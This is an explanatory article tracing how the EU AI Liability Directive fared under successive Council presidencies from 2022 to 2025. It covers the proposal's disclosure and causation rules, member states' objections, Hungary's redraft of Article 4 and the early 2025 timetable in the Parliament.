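# EU Council presidencies and the AI Liability Directive, 2022–2025

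## What the AI Liability Directive proposed and how the Council handles a proposal

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law on compensation for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the institution that drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 28 September 2022. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law. This one would have changed what people must prove when they sue over damage done by an AI system. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The Council never agreed on a position, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

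### The problem the Commission named

In Europe, a person who sues a stranger for damages usually has to prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally, and that this conduct caused the loss. The European Commission argued in the explanatory text of its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that AI can make both too hard to prove. Many people take part in designing, developing, deploying and operating a high-risk AI system, so a victim may not know whom to sue. Even a victim who knows may be unable to show that the defendant's conduct, such as supplying a particular input, led an opaque system to produce the harmful output. Investigating this costs money up front, and the Commission feared that some victims would never bring a claim.

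The Commission also made an economic argument, which it needed because it based the proposal on the EU's power to keep the internal market working. It expected judges to adapt existing rules case by case and governments to write new ones, leaving companies that trade across borders unsure of their liability under 27 legal systems. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so cited liability as an obstacle, making it the most cited external obstacle in that group. The evidence that national laws would diverge was mostly about possible future changes. The Commission cited AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned initiatives to clarify liability.

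In 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for certain AI systems. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public supported the idea in the Commission's consultation, while most businesses that replied thought it disproportionate. The Commission chose the mildest option it had considered, a rebuttable presumption, under which the court takes a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it. It declined to reverse the burden of proof altogether and deferred the question of strict liability to a review five years after the directive would take effect in national law.

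### Article 3: getting at the evidence

The AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, requires companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to keep documentation and logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposal would have let national courts order a system's provider (its developer) or its professional user to hand over relevant evidence.

A person could apply for disclosure even before suing, but only if the company had refused a direct request and the applicant could present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could also order disclosure from providers and users who were not defendants, but only after the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get the material from the defendant. Courts had to limit any order to what was necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account.

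Under the article's fifth paragraph, if a defendant in a damages claim defied a disclosure order, the court would have had to presume the breach of the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. If a developer defied an order to disclose its training-data records, for example, the court would have presumed that the data fell short of the AI Act's standards unless the developer proved otherwise. Refusing a victim's request before any court was involved carried no such penalty.

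### Article 4: presuming the causal link

Proof of fault still leaves a gap. The victim has to connect what a human did wrong with what the machine then produced. Under Article 4 courts would have presumed that connection if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
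2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that this output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

A claim of this kind is a chain that runs from fault to output to damage. The claimant still had to prove the fault and the last step, from output to damage. The presumption covered only the step in the middle, and even there the judge first had to find an influence reasonably likely. The Commission gave examples of what would pass. If someone ran a system outside the area in which it was supposed to operate, and the damage happened there, an influence was reasonably likely. A failure to file documents or register with an authority would not count, since paperwork of that sort has no plausible effect on an output. (Hungary's presidency later suggested making the link much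 easier to presume, as MLex, a regulatory news service, reported.)

The rules then varied with the system and the defendant. For high-risk systems, a claimant suing a provider had to show a breach of one of five sets of AI Act requirements, covering the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of faults. A claimant suing a professional user had only to prove that the user had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring the system, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose. Either kind of defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant could reasonably access the evidence and expertise needed to prove the causal link without it. That gave companies a reason to keep good records and share them.

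For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only where the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Private individuals would face it only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or if they had both the duty and the ability to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. Someone who simply switched on an AI product for its intended use would not face it. In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

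### An invented example

Suppose that an employer buys a recruitment filter meant to rank applicants by qualifications and experience, and that the filter counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The employer also feeds it every applicant's home address, which is irrelevant to that purpose. The filter rejects a well-qualified woman, and nobody at the company looks at her application. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, also uses AI recruitment software to illustrate the claims the proposal was meant to cover.

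She would first have to prove that the employer put the addresses into the system. If she could not, she could ask for the input records and, if refused, go to court for them. She would need to give the court facts that made her suspicion plausible, such as the speed of the rejection or a friend with a weaker CV and a better postcode who got an interview. If she sued and the employer defied a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach. The judge would then have to find it reasonably likely that the addresses had influenced the result. Finally, she would have to prove that the rejection caused her a loss that her country's law compensates, such as the wages of a job she would otherwise have had.

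In return, the court would presume that the addresses led the filter to reject her. She would not have to prove how the software weighed a postcode against a degree. The employer could rebut the presumption by rerunning her application without the address and showing that the filter still rejected her.

The loss might well be the hardest part of her case, since another candidate could have beaten her anyway, and the directive left that question entirely to national law. It also matters that no human reviewed her application, because the Commission did not mean the directive to cover damage that follows from a human assessment in which the AI system only supplied information or advice. It reasoned that such a decision is no harder to trace than any other. If a recruiter had read the filter's score and then rejected her, the ordinary rules would probably have applied. The proposal contained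 no test of how thorough the recruiter's assessment had to be.

### Two neighbouring laws

The Commission proposed the Product Liability Directive on the same day, and it became law in 2024. It makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It covers software and AI systems, as the legal magazine CEE Legal Matters explains in *AI and Product Liability*, but it applies only to producers and to certain types of damage, mainly to individuals. The AI Liability Directive would have covered fault by anyone, including a business that only uses AI, and any damage and any victim that national law recognises, including companies. Product liability would not help the rejected applicant against the employer, which did not produce the filter, and the filter may have worked exactly as designed.

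The AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims to prevent harm. It places duties on those who develop and use AI systems, with stricter duties where the risk is higher, and enforces them through checks, monitoring and administrative penalties. It does not provide compensation for people who are harmed. The Commission wanted civil courts to be able to treat a breach of those duties as the fault in a claim for damages. But the AI Act was itself still a proposal when the Commission proposed the liability directive in September 2022, so the Commission had to put references to the Act's articles in square brackets, to be filled in later. Some terms also changed, and the professional "user" in the 2022 text became a "deployer" in the final Act.

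### The route through the Council

Most EU laws pass only if the Parliament and the Council approve the same text. In the Council, a working party of national experts first goes through the articles and their technical problems. For this proposal, that is the Working Party on Civil Law Matters. More sensitive or political questions go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The ministers may then adopt a general approach, the Council's political position on the text. The member state holding the six-month presidency chairs most Council meetings and decides how much time each proposal gets.

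The general approach normally doubles as the mandate for negotiating with the Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Legislative transparency approach* (2019), a paper that its secretariat put to the ambassadors for endorsement, allows a presidency to ask Coreper for the mandate instead if it thinks a general approach would hamper the work. Coreper gave the mandate for the Product Liability Directive in this way in June 2023. A working party cannot give a mandate. Once both institutions have a position, they look for a compromise in meetings with the Commission known as trilogues, where the presidency speaks for the Council. The Council and the Parliament must then each formally approve the result.

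The first reading has no time limit, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. A proposal can therefore remain with the experts through successive presidencies without anyone voting it down.

When the Council votes on a Commission proposal of this kind, it needs a qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. States that together hold more than 35% of the population can block a text, but only if there are at least four of them, so three large countries cannot stop the other 24. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), writing for the Parliament's research service, put the threshold at "at least 35%", but opponents with exactly 35% would leave the supporters with the 65% they need. Thirteen states of any size can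 also block a text, because only fourteen then remain. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a presidency has to win over undecided states as well as opposed ones.

Seven presidencies held office while the proposal was pending:

- Czechia, July to December 2022
- Sweden, January to June 2023
- Spain, July to December 2023
- Belgium, January to June 2024
- Hungary, July to December 2024
- Poland, January to June 2025
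- Denmark, July to December 2025

### What the Council's record consists of

Most of what the Council published about the proposal's progress is in overview notes, which the presidency sends to national delegations before a meeting of justice and home affairs ministers. Each note summarises where the pending proposals in that field stand. The Council of the EU's *Overview of the current legislative proposals under the Czech Presidency* (2022) is dated 7 December 2022, one day before such a meeting. The entries are short and typically give the date and aim of the Commission's proposal, the working party in charge, the meetings held and sometimes the next step. The Swedish presidency's note of June 2023 covers both the AI Liability Directive and the Product Liability Directive in a single paragraph.

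Ministers received these notes for information. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025) for their June 2025 meeting lists "Current legislative proposals" under "Any other business", and the Council's *Draft minutes* (2025) identify the Polish presidency's overview note as the paper for that item. The same agenda scheduled decisions on the Council's position, partial in one case, on two other civil-law proposals, which concerned insolvency and the protection of vulnerable adults. Both had come from the same working party and were newer than the AI Liability Directive.

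In a progress report, a presidency tells ambassadors or ministers how talks on a particular file stand. The Spanish presidency's overview note of December 2023 records that ministers received one in December 2022 on a regulation against child sexual abuse. That note mentions no progress report on the AI Liability Directive, and neither do the Czech, Swedish, Hungarian (December 2024) or Polish (June 2025) notes. The entries are brief, so the omission would prove little by itself, but it is consistent with the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, which records only preliminary working party discussions in the Council.

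The overview notes are useful for dates and meetings, but their entries on this proposal do not give any government's opinion of it. The working party's own papers are more useful for that. The Austrian Parliament's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), an entry in its database of EU documents, lists a presentation that the Belgian presidency gave to the experts on 17 May 2024. Three more papers followed in the Council that year: a version of the proposal that the Commission's staff updated to match the final AI Act (July 2024), written comments from member states (October 2024) and a Hungarian discussion paper (October 2024) for a meeting on 11 November.

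## The Czech, Swedish, Spanish and Belgian presidencies, October 2022 to June 2024

The national experts worked on the AI Liability Directive for less than three months before they set it aside. Under the Czech presidency, they heard a first presentation of both liability proposals on 28 October 2022, exactly a month after the Commission proposed them, and held a general exchange of views. They began examining the articles on 1 and 2 December, according to the Council of the EU's Czech overview note of 7 December.

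Sweden took over the presidency in January 2023. The experts finished their first examination of the articles on 12 January, and work then stopped. In its first overview note, issued on 3 March, the Swedish presidency wrote that talks would resume "at a later stage following the progress of the negotiations" on the AI Act, and that the working party would concentrate on the Product Liability Directive in the meantime (Council of the European Union, 2023).

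The working party also had plenty of other business. The day after it finished with the AI Liability Directive, it started on the articles of a regulation on recognising parenthood across borders. Five days later it took up a directive on insolvency, and by early March it had met ten times on a directive against abusive lawsuits. The working party meets in separate line-ups for some subjects, so these proposals did not all need the same experts, but they all took up the presidency's time.

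### Sixteen months without a meeting

The Swedish presidency repeated its sentence about the AI Act almost unchanged in a second note on 6 June (Council of the European Union, 2023). Spain, which took over in July, used the same wording in its note of 17 October. Neither Spanish note mentions a meeting on the proposal during Spain's term.

The condition for resuming talks changed under Spain. In the note of 29 November 2023, the Council told delegations that talks would resume after the "finalization" of the AI Act negotiations, whereas Sweden had asked only for progress. The change may have been only redrafting, but it set a later starting point. The Spanish presidency also justified the link by saying that compensation claims could rest on breaches of the AI Act.

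Members of the Parliament had also decided to put the proposal on hold until there was a deal on the AI Act (Euronews, 2024), so the Parliament was not pressing the Council to move faster.

### The Product Liability Directive moves ahead

The Product Liability Directive went to the same working party as the AI Liability Directive, and the two at first shared meetings. They then diverged considerably, as shown in the presidencies' notes, including the Council of the European Union's *Overview of the current legislative proposals under the Belgian Presidency* (28 February 2024).

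| Date | AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Commission proposes it | Commission proposes it |
| 28 October 2022 | Experts exchange first views | Experts exchange first views |
| 1–2 December 2022 | Experts begin on the articles | Experts begin on the articles |
| 12 January 2023 | Experts finish first examination; talks stop | |
| 15 February 2023 | | Experts discuss a first compromise draft |
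| 14 June 2023 | | Coreper approves a negotiating mandate |
| 18 October 2023 | | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 23 October 2023 | | First trilogue |
| 14 December 2023 | | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 24 January 2024 | | Coreper confirms the agreement |
| 12 March 2024 | | Parliament adopts its first-reading position |
| 17 May 2024 | Experts discuss it again | |

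The Product Liability Directive went from proposal to negotiating mandate in eight and a half months. Sweden wrote several compromise drafts for it, and Spain aimed to reach a deal with the Parliament before the end of 2023. Neither presidency recorded a compromise draft or a target date for the AI Liability Directive.

Some lawyers later confused the history of the AI Liability Directive with that of the Product Liability Directive. Covington & Burling's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* (2024) states that the Parliament and the Council informally agreed on the text of the AI Liability Directive in December 2023. Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* (2024) states that the Parliament adopted a first-reading position on the proposal in March 2024. The proposal reached neither stage, and both dates fit the Product Liability Directive instead.

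### Why the proposal depended on the AI Act

The AI Liability Directive took its main terms from the AI Act, where negotiators were still rewriting them. Linklaters noted that the definition of an "AI system" and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk both changed considerably during the negotiations. A narrower definition would have reduced the scope of the whole directive, and a shorter list of high-risk systems would have let fewer people ask a court for evidence, since that right applied only to those systems.

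The final Act also lets a provider conclude, in some cases, that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a category on the Act's list. The Netherlands later asked whether a person suing for damages would be bound by the provider's assessment or could prove it wrong in court. The experts could hardly have settled this question in January 2023, before the Act's text was final.

The directive also depended on the Act's duties, and the Commission had listed the breaches that could trigger the presumption before the Act was finished. France made this point in written comments, which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 17 October 2024. It suggested that several duties from the final Act might belong on the lists for providers and professional users, including the duty of some users to assess a system's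 effect on fundamental rights before using it. France also noted that the Act now placed substantial obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk, and that the proposal did not specifically cover those providers.

In a separate July 2024 paper, reproduced by the EU affairs website IEU Monitoring (2024), Commission staff reviewed new and amended provisions of the AI Act that could be relevant to the directive. They took no position on whether the directive needed amending.

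### Whether the pause was justified

Ministers had good reason not to agree on a final text in 2023. They would have been attaching legal consequences to breaches of duties still under negotiation, and they might have had to reopen the deal once the AI Act was settled.

The unfinished AI Act was a weaker reason to stop talks altogether. Some of the hardest questions had little to do with the Act's wording. Governments could have discussed whether their national laws already gave victims enough help, or whether courts should order companies to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins. Several raised these points in writing in October 2024. The general rule on causation in Article 4 also covered breaches of duties under other EU laws and national law, so the experts could have worked on it without the final Act.

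While the AI Liability Directive waited for the AI Act, the Council continued work on another proposal that depended on unfinished legislation. This was a directive on giving authorities access to registers of bank accounts, and it used several definitions from a package of anti-money-laundering laws still under negotiation. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the directive on 6 June 2023 and left only the final confirmation until the package was agreed. Coreper gave that confirmation on 14 February 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Liability Directive needed the AI Act's duties as well as its definitions.

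Some governments may also have found the pause convenient because they had little interest in the proposal. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, published by the law firm Bird & Bird after the withdrawal, reports that governments had shown little interest since the proposal was presented and that diplomats expressed indifference. The overview notes give only the AI Act as the reason for waiting, so they neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

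Whatever the motive, the delay changed the argument over the AI Liability Directive. In January 2023 both liability laws were drafts, and governments could still have decided what each would cover. By the spring of 2024 the Product Liability Directive was nearly finished and explicitly covered software, so supporters of the AI Liability Directive had to show why it was needed alongside a law that governments had already agreed on.

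### Belgium reopens the discussion

Belgium took over in January 2024. In its note of 28 February, the presidency wrote that discussions on the directive "will be resumed now that agreement has been reached" on the AI Act. It gave no date or goal for them, but for three other proposals in the same note, on corruption, victims' rights and the enforcement of data protection law, it aimed for a general approach before the end of June.

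The experts met on 17 May, eleven weeks after that note and four days before the AI Act was formally adopted. The proposal was the only substantive item on the agenda, which the Council of the EU sent out on 30 April. The Belgian presidency was to present the relevant parts of the AI Act, and the Commission was to explain how the proposal fitted with the Act and the new Product Liability Directive. An exchange of views would follow.

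The agenda included no drafting. Its supporting documents were the Commission's original proposal, with the annexed papers, and a working paper from 2022. The experts would therefore discuss a text whose references to the AI Act were more than a year and a half old.

Later comments show a small part of the discussion. Austria wrote in October that the Commission had told the last working party meeting, presumably this one, that the directive was not meant to create new obligations for providers or professional users of AI. Austria asked whether companies would then have to disclose only the records that the AI Act already required them to keep. If so, it thought the directive should make that clear.

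In its final note, the Council of the European Union's *Overview of the current legislative proposals under the Belgian Presidency* (2024), dated 11 June, Belgium confirmed that discussions had been on hold since January 2023. It wrote that it had held the May meeting to discuss the impact of the two finished laws and exchange views, but reported no conclusion or next step. It did give a plan for another stalled civil-law proposal, on the assignment of claims, for which talks with the Parliament would resume after the European elections.

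### How much support was left in May 2024

France later described the May meeting much more bluntly, writing in its October comments that "the majority of Member States, including France, expressed major reservations about continuing negotiations". France had an interest in describing it this way, because it was using the point to argue against resuming negotiations. But the comments went to every other delegation, including those that had attended the meeting and could have contradicted the claim.

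The nearest thing to a second source is a press report from two weeks after the meeting. Brandstätter (2024), in *EU’s AI liability rules might not arrive after all*, reported for MLex that the proposal could be dropped because both the Parliament and the Council were questioning the need for it. According to *EU AI Liability Directive in doubt* (2024), LexisNexis' summary of MLex's reporting, an EU official told MLex that most countries preferred to wait for a study that the Parliament had commissioned from its research service, and that France and the Netherlands were particularly sceptical. The main worry was too much regulation of the AI sector.

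This only partly supports France's account. It suggests that most governments did not want to press ahead, but a government that wants to read a study first has not necessarily decided against the law. The official's remarks, as summarised, also do not refer to the meeting of 17 May.

Other governments also referred to earlier doubts in their written comments. Sweden wrote in October that it supported the general aim of helping victims but had, "along with several other Member States", already objected to parts of the proposal and questioned the need for it. Finland said it had already made clear that it strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit. Neither comment shows that the doubters were a majority. Linklaters also wrote in June 2024 of "several" doubtful states, but it named none, and its mistake about the Parliament's vote is a reason for caution.

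If France was right that a majority of the 27 member states had reservations, the proposal was in serious trouble, because that meant at least 14 states, and 13 can block a text. Those governments might have accepted a simpler text, but the presidency never offered them one. Hungary was due to take over the presidency on 1 July and, according to Linklaters, had already indicated that the Council was unlikely to agree on a general approach in the near term.

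## The Hungarian presidency's attempt to revive the proposal, July to December 2024

Hungary took over the presidency on 1 July 2024. On 24 July, Commission staff sent national delegations three papers on how the AI Liability Directive related to the two laws that had moved ahead of it.

The Council of the European Union circulated an updated text of the directive that aligned its wording with the final AI Act. Austria later described the changes as minimal.

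In the paper on the AI Act's new duties, also circulated through the Council, the staff asked whether each duty was directly intended to protect against the damage a claimant might suffer, as the presumption required. A professional user's duty to put a trained person in charge of a high-risk system seemed likely to qualify, since that person could stop the system before it did harm. The staff were less encouraging about the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into other products. They described these duties as "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm".

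The remaining paper, also from the Council of the European Union, dealt with what the AI Liability Directive would add to the Product Liability Directive. Suppose a car insurer's AI system for setting premiums discriminates against a customer because its developer trained it on irrelevant data. The customer has lost money but suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so the Product Liability Directive gives her no claim. She could sue the developer for negligence under national law, and the AI Liability Directive would help her prove the case. It would also help a company whose car was hit by a street-cleaning robot, since the company could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, which only individuals can use.

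### The Parliament's study proposes a bigger law

Most governments had reportedly been waiting for a study that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had requested. The Parliament's research service published it on 19 September, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker criticised the Commission for leaving out policy options and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. He recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. He also recommended replacing the directive with a software liability regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

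The argument for including ordinary software was that fault and causation can be just as hard to prove for a complex program without AI. According to Noerr's summary, *AI Liability Directive study of the EU Parliament on AI liability*, the Parliament's study therefore recommended applying disclosure and the presumption of causality to software generally.

Governments in the Council that doubted the need for a narrow law now had a study recommending a much wider one. Latvia cited the study to support considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Denmark cited it as a reason for caution, because a presumption might end up covering all software.

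On 30 September 2024, Bertuzzi reported for MLex (*EU countries quizzed over key concepts of AI Liability Directive*) that the Council was restarting discussions after a pause to wait for the study. That pause is probably why Stieffatre wrote for Agence Europe in January 2025 (*Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*) that the proposal had been on hold "for a time" under Hungary. The Council's documents are consistent with a pause over the summer, and they show that Hungary then consulted governments, redrafted Article 4 and held a meeting, all within seven weeks.

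### Four questions, fourteen replies

On 26 September the presidency sent governments four questions:

1. How does national law help a victim find out whom to sue, and could a victim who sued the wrong people first recover the legal costs?
2. Should claimants have to seek evidence from the defendant before a court orders a third party to disclose it, and does national law allow evidence to be taken before a lawsuit?
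3. When does national law allow the disclosure of trade secrets?
4. Should the presumption of a causal link, or the conditions for it, change?

Fourteen governments replied, and the Council of the European Union circulated their comments on 17 October. Germany and Spain, two of the EU's four most populous countries, did not reply. The table summarises what the fourteen wrote on the two most disputed points.

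| Member state | Presumption of a causal link | Evidence before a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Acceptable in principle; national stakeholders disagree on the details | National law generally does not allow it |
| Belgium | Too complicated for the benefit it gives victims | Does not exist in national law |
| Croatia | Accepts it as proposed | Possible if evidence may be lost |
| Czechia | Simplify considerably | Allowed in competition cases, or to secure evidence at risk |
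| Denmark | Go no further than a rebuttable presumption | Possible in some circumstances |
| Finland | Very difficult to understand; simplify | Strongly opposes the proposed procedure |
| France | Too imprecise and complex | National law already allows it |
| Italy | Could stay, under conditions | Possible in limited cases, usually urgent ones |
| Latvia | Consider strict liability | Possible if evidence may be hard to obtain later |
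| Lithuania | Could stay, with fewer conditions | Proposed procedure interferes too much with national law |
| Netherlands | Supports the tool; simplify and widen it | National law already allows it |
| Poland | Test for lower-risk systems is too vague | Possible to preserve evidence |
| Portugal | No comment yet | Possible if evidence may be lost |
| Sweden | Remove it | National law already has largely similar rules |

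The presumption had more support than the directive as a whole. Croatia accepted it because its own law already presumes causation when a dangerous object or activity is involved in the damage. Austria, Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands were also willing to keep some version of it, though Lithuania said its position was not final.

### Did victims need another law?

France opposed resuming negotiations. It argued that French courts could already order a party to produce evidence or presume a causal link, and that victims could often claim under the Product Liability Directive without proving fault. Sweden also considered its own disclosure rules adequate. Finland said victims could already turn to lawyers, legal aid and, where a crime was involved, the police, and saw no sign that these were insufficient in AI cases.

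Czechia thought it too early to judge because nobody yet had experience with such cases. It also feared that the directive could make matters worse. Czech law already makes some defendants liable without fault, for example for damage caused by vehicles or business operations, and a new fault-based law for AI might draw attention away from these more generous rules.

These replies show that victims had legal tools available, but not how well those tools worked when the AI system was opaque. The lack of cases could mean that little harm had occurred, or that the cost of proving a claim had put victims off, as the Commission feared.

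### Would the proposal help victims enough?

Belgium's main complaint was that victims would have to master a complicated system to get help with only one link in the causal chain. It gave the example of a company that fails to monitor its AI system. Monitoring usually starts after the system has produced an output, so the company could easily show that the output would have been the same even with monitoring. Belgium thought it would be more useful to presume the link between the output and the damage.

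Belgium also objected to the exclusion of cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice. It quoted an earlier article in which Hacker warned that companies could avoid the rules by having staff "rubberstamp" the system's decisions. Belgium would have preferred special rules for AI inside the Product Liability Directive, but the EU had already adopted that law.

The Netherlands illustrated the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed even though the software recognised it. The victim would have to prove that the software was to blame before she could use the presumption, and she would struggle to do so. The Netherlands suggested presuming the whole causal link between the defendant's fault and the damage. It also proposed workshops on concrete cases, so that governments could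 agree on the problem before returning to the text.

The Dutch government thought that Article 4 would make claims harder to prove than they already were in the Netherlands. The directive was meant to set only a minimum level of protection, but the Netherlands argued that the article's exceptions, which stated when courts could not apply the presumption, contradicted that aim.

### Disagreements over disclosure and scope

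Some countries with no procedure for seeking evidence before suing considered the proposed right to do so an intrusion, while France and Sweden already had similar rules and saw little need for more. Lithuania thought that allowing disclosure only after a lawsuit had begun helped prevent abuse and improper access to data. Italy feared more unfounded claims. It preferred that the claimant first set out the elements of the case, after which a judge could order a technical examination and bind the experts to secrecy.

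Governments also disagreed about which AI systems to cover. In its reply to the Council, Denmark asked for a directive limited to high-risk systems, arguing that suppliers of other systems would otherwise feel pressure to pay for safeguards that the AI Act requires only for high-risk ones. Belgium asked why the victims of lower-risk systems should receive less protection. Poland worried that they might receive none, because their claims would depend on whether a judge found causation "excessively difficult" to prove, and the proposal did not explain how to decide that.

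No redraft could have satisfied all of these governments. Limiting the directive to high-risk systems, as Denmark requested, would have widened the gap that worried Belgium and Poland.

### The Commission's case for common rules

The Commission mainly answered the argument that national law was enough by saying that national laws differ. The updated proposal that the Council of the European Union circulated cited an economic study for the Commission, which estimated that harmonising some of the rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission put the additional market value at roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion.

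The October replies support the claim that national laws differ. In the Netherlands, a victim could seek evidence before suing, which was generally not possible in Austria. But the directive would have removed only some of these differences, because it left the basic rules on fault and compensation to each country. The economic estimate is weaker evidence than the legal comparison because it dates from 2021, before anyone knew what the AI Act or the new Product Liability Directive would contain.

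The July examples are a better answer to France's point about product liability. They include people whom the Product Liability Directive plainly does not help, such as a customer charged a discriminatory insurance premium. But Czechia asked for clarification about discrimination cases too. Some EU equality laws already shift the burden of proof towards the defendant, and Hacker's study suggested that liability for discrimination might be strict, which would put such claims outside a directive on fault. The Commission's July papers had not dealt with this point.

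### Hungary rewrites Article 4

On 25 October the presidency issued a discussion paper with a much shorter Article 4. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* that Hungary hoped to renew interest in the proposal while France led an effort to defeat it.

The paper, published by the Council of the European Union, lists these changes:

- It removes the reference to a "duty of care" from the condition on fault.
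- It removes the "reasonably likely" test for whether the fault influenced the AI system's output.
- It removes proof that the output caused the damage as a condition for the presumption, although the claimant would still have to prove this to win.
- It deletes the separate rules for high-risk systems and the lists of AI Act breaches.
- It deletes the exception for cases in which the claimant can reasonably obtain the necessary evidence and expertise, and the "excessively difficult" test for lower-risk systems.
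- It lets each member state decide whether to exempt people who use AI privately.

Many of these changes responded to the October comments. Belgium and France had complained that the reference to a duty of care imposed an EU definition of fault. The Netherlands had asked for the exceptions to be removed, and the new rule on private users closely followed its suggested wording. The Council had spent more than a year waiting for the AI Act, and the presidency now proposed to remove nearly all of Article 4's dependence on it.

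The simpler text left unclear what a claimant had to show about the fault's influence on the output. Claimants could hardly be required to prove that influence, because the court was supposed to presume it. The redraft therefore makes most sense if proof of fault alone would trigger the presumption. That would be much easier for claimants, but a company might then have to disprove an implausible connection between its fault and the output. The "reasonably likely" test had allowed judges to reject such cases at the start.

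The presidency left Article 3, on disclosure, unchanged and asked governments whether they accepted its extra help for people who had not yet sued, and whether its wording on evidence and trade secrets should follow the Product Liability Directive. It also asked whether the AI Act was enough to help victims find the person liable, since some governments had pointed to the Act's public database of high-risk systems. The database might help a victim identify whom to sue, but it would not provide the records needed to prove the case.

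### The rejected applicant under the new text

The woman rejected by the recruitment filter would still have to prove that the employer was at fault for feeding applicants' home addresses into it. This could be harder than before in one respect, because the original Article 4 expressly treated a professional user's use of irrelevant input data as a sufficient breach. Without that provision, she might first have to persuade the judge that using the addresses counted as fault at all. The judge might well agree, since the AI Act requires input data to be relevant.

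Once she had proved fault, the judge would presume that the addresses had led to the rejection, and would no longer have to decide first whether this was reasonably likely. The company could no longer avoid the presumption by arguing that she had access to enough evidence and expertise, but it could still try to disprove the link.

The redraft did not help the claimant prove her loss, even though Belgium and the Netherlands had both asked for a presumption that covered the damage. It also did not address Belgium's worry about rubber-stamping.

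The customer charged a discriminatory car insurance premium would have gained more from Hungary's version, which removed the requirement to convince the judge that causation was excessively difficult to prove. The original text would have applied that requirement to her because the Commission did not consider the pricing system high-risk.

### The meeting of 11 November

The experts discussed the paper on 11 November. The proposal was the only substantive item on the agenda, and the Council of the EU had scheduled it for an exchange of views.

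Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that a large share of countries at the meeting saw no added value in the directive. France, Italy and Denmark were "particularly vocal in trying to kill the file". Some governments wanted to wait until the overlapping laws applied, and some still found the provisions too complex.

France's opposition was unsurprising, since it considered the law unnecessary and a simpler Article 4 did not address that objection. The redraft also applied the same presumption to all AI systems, the opposite of what Denmark had requested. In October, Italy had been willing to keep the presumption if it did not become strict liability in disguise and if claimants first made concrete attempts to prove causation. The new text did not require such attempts, which may explain why Italy had become one of the strongest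 opponents by November, although Bertuzzi's report does not give Italy's reasons.

### Could France, Italy and Denmark have blocked it?

France, Italy and Denmark could not have blocked the law by themselves. A block requires at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France has about 68 million inhabitants, Italy 59 million and Denmark 6 million, which together make up 30% of the EU's roughly 449 million.

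However, they needed only Germany, Spain or Poland as a fourth state, and an abstention would have been enough. Without any of those three, the Netherlands and Sweden together would have brought the total to about 36%. Sweden had already asked for the presumption to be removed, but the Netherlands might have accepted a simpler text.

This calculation shows only what could have happened in a formal vote, and no vote took place on 11 November. Bertuzzi's "large share" of countries is too vague to show whether the opponents already had a blocking minority.

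The presidency's overview note of 10 December, issued by the Council of the EU, covers the meeting in one sentence, which records that Hungary organised a discussion of its paper but gives no result and no plan for another meeting. Hungary reported that the experts had finished their first technical examination of the regulation on protecting vulnerable adults, which the same working party handled. They had reached that stage on the AI Liability Directive in January 2023.

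## The withdrawal and the reactions to it, from January 2025

Poland took over the presidency in January 2025 and expressed interest in continuing work on the AI Liability Directive, according to the European Parliament's history of the file. The Parliament was also beginning substantive work on the proposal, led by its Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). The rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position, was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Voss had written the 2020 resolution in which the Parliament asked for strict liability.

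Freeman, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, reported that Voss set out a timetable on 21 January. Voss opened a six-week consultation on 3 February and planned to publish a draft report on 4 June. JURI would vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February 2026. The Parliament would then have had a position almost three and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and the Council would still have needed its own.

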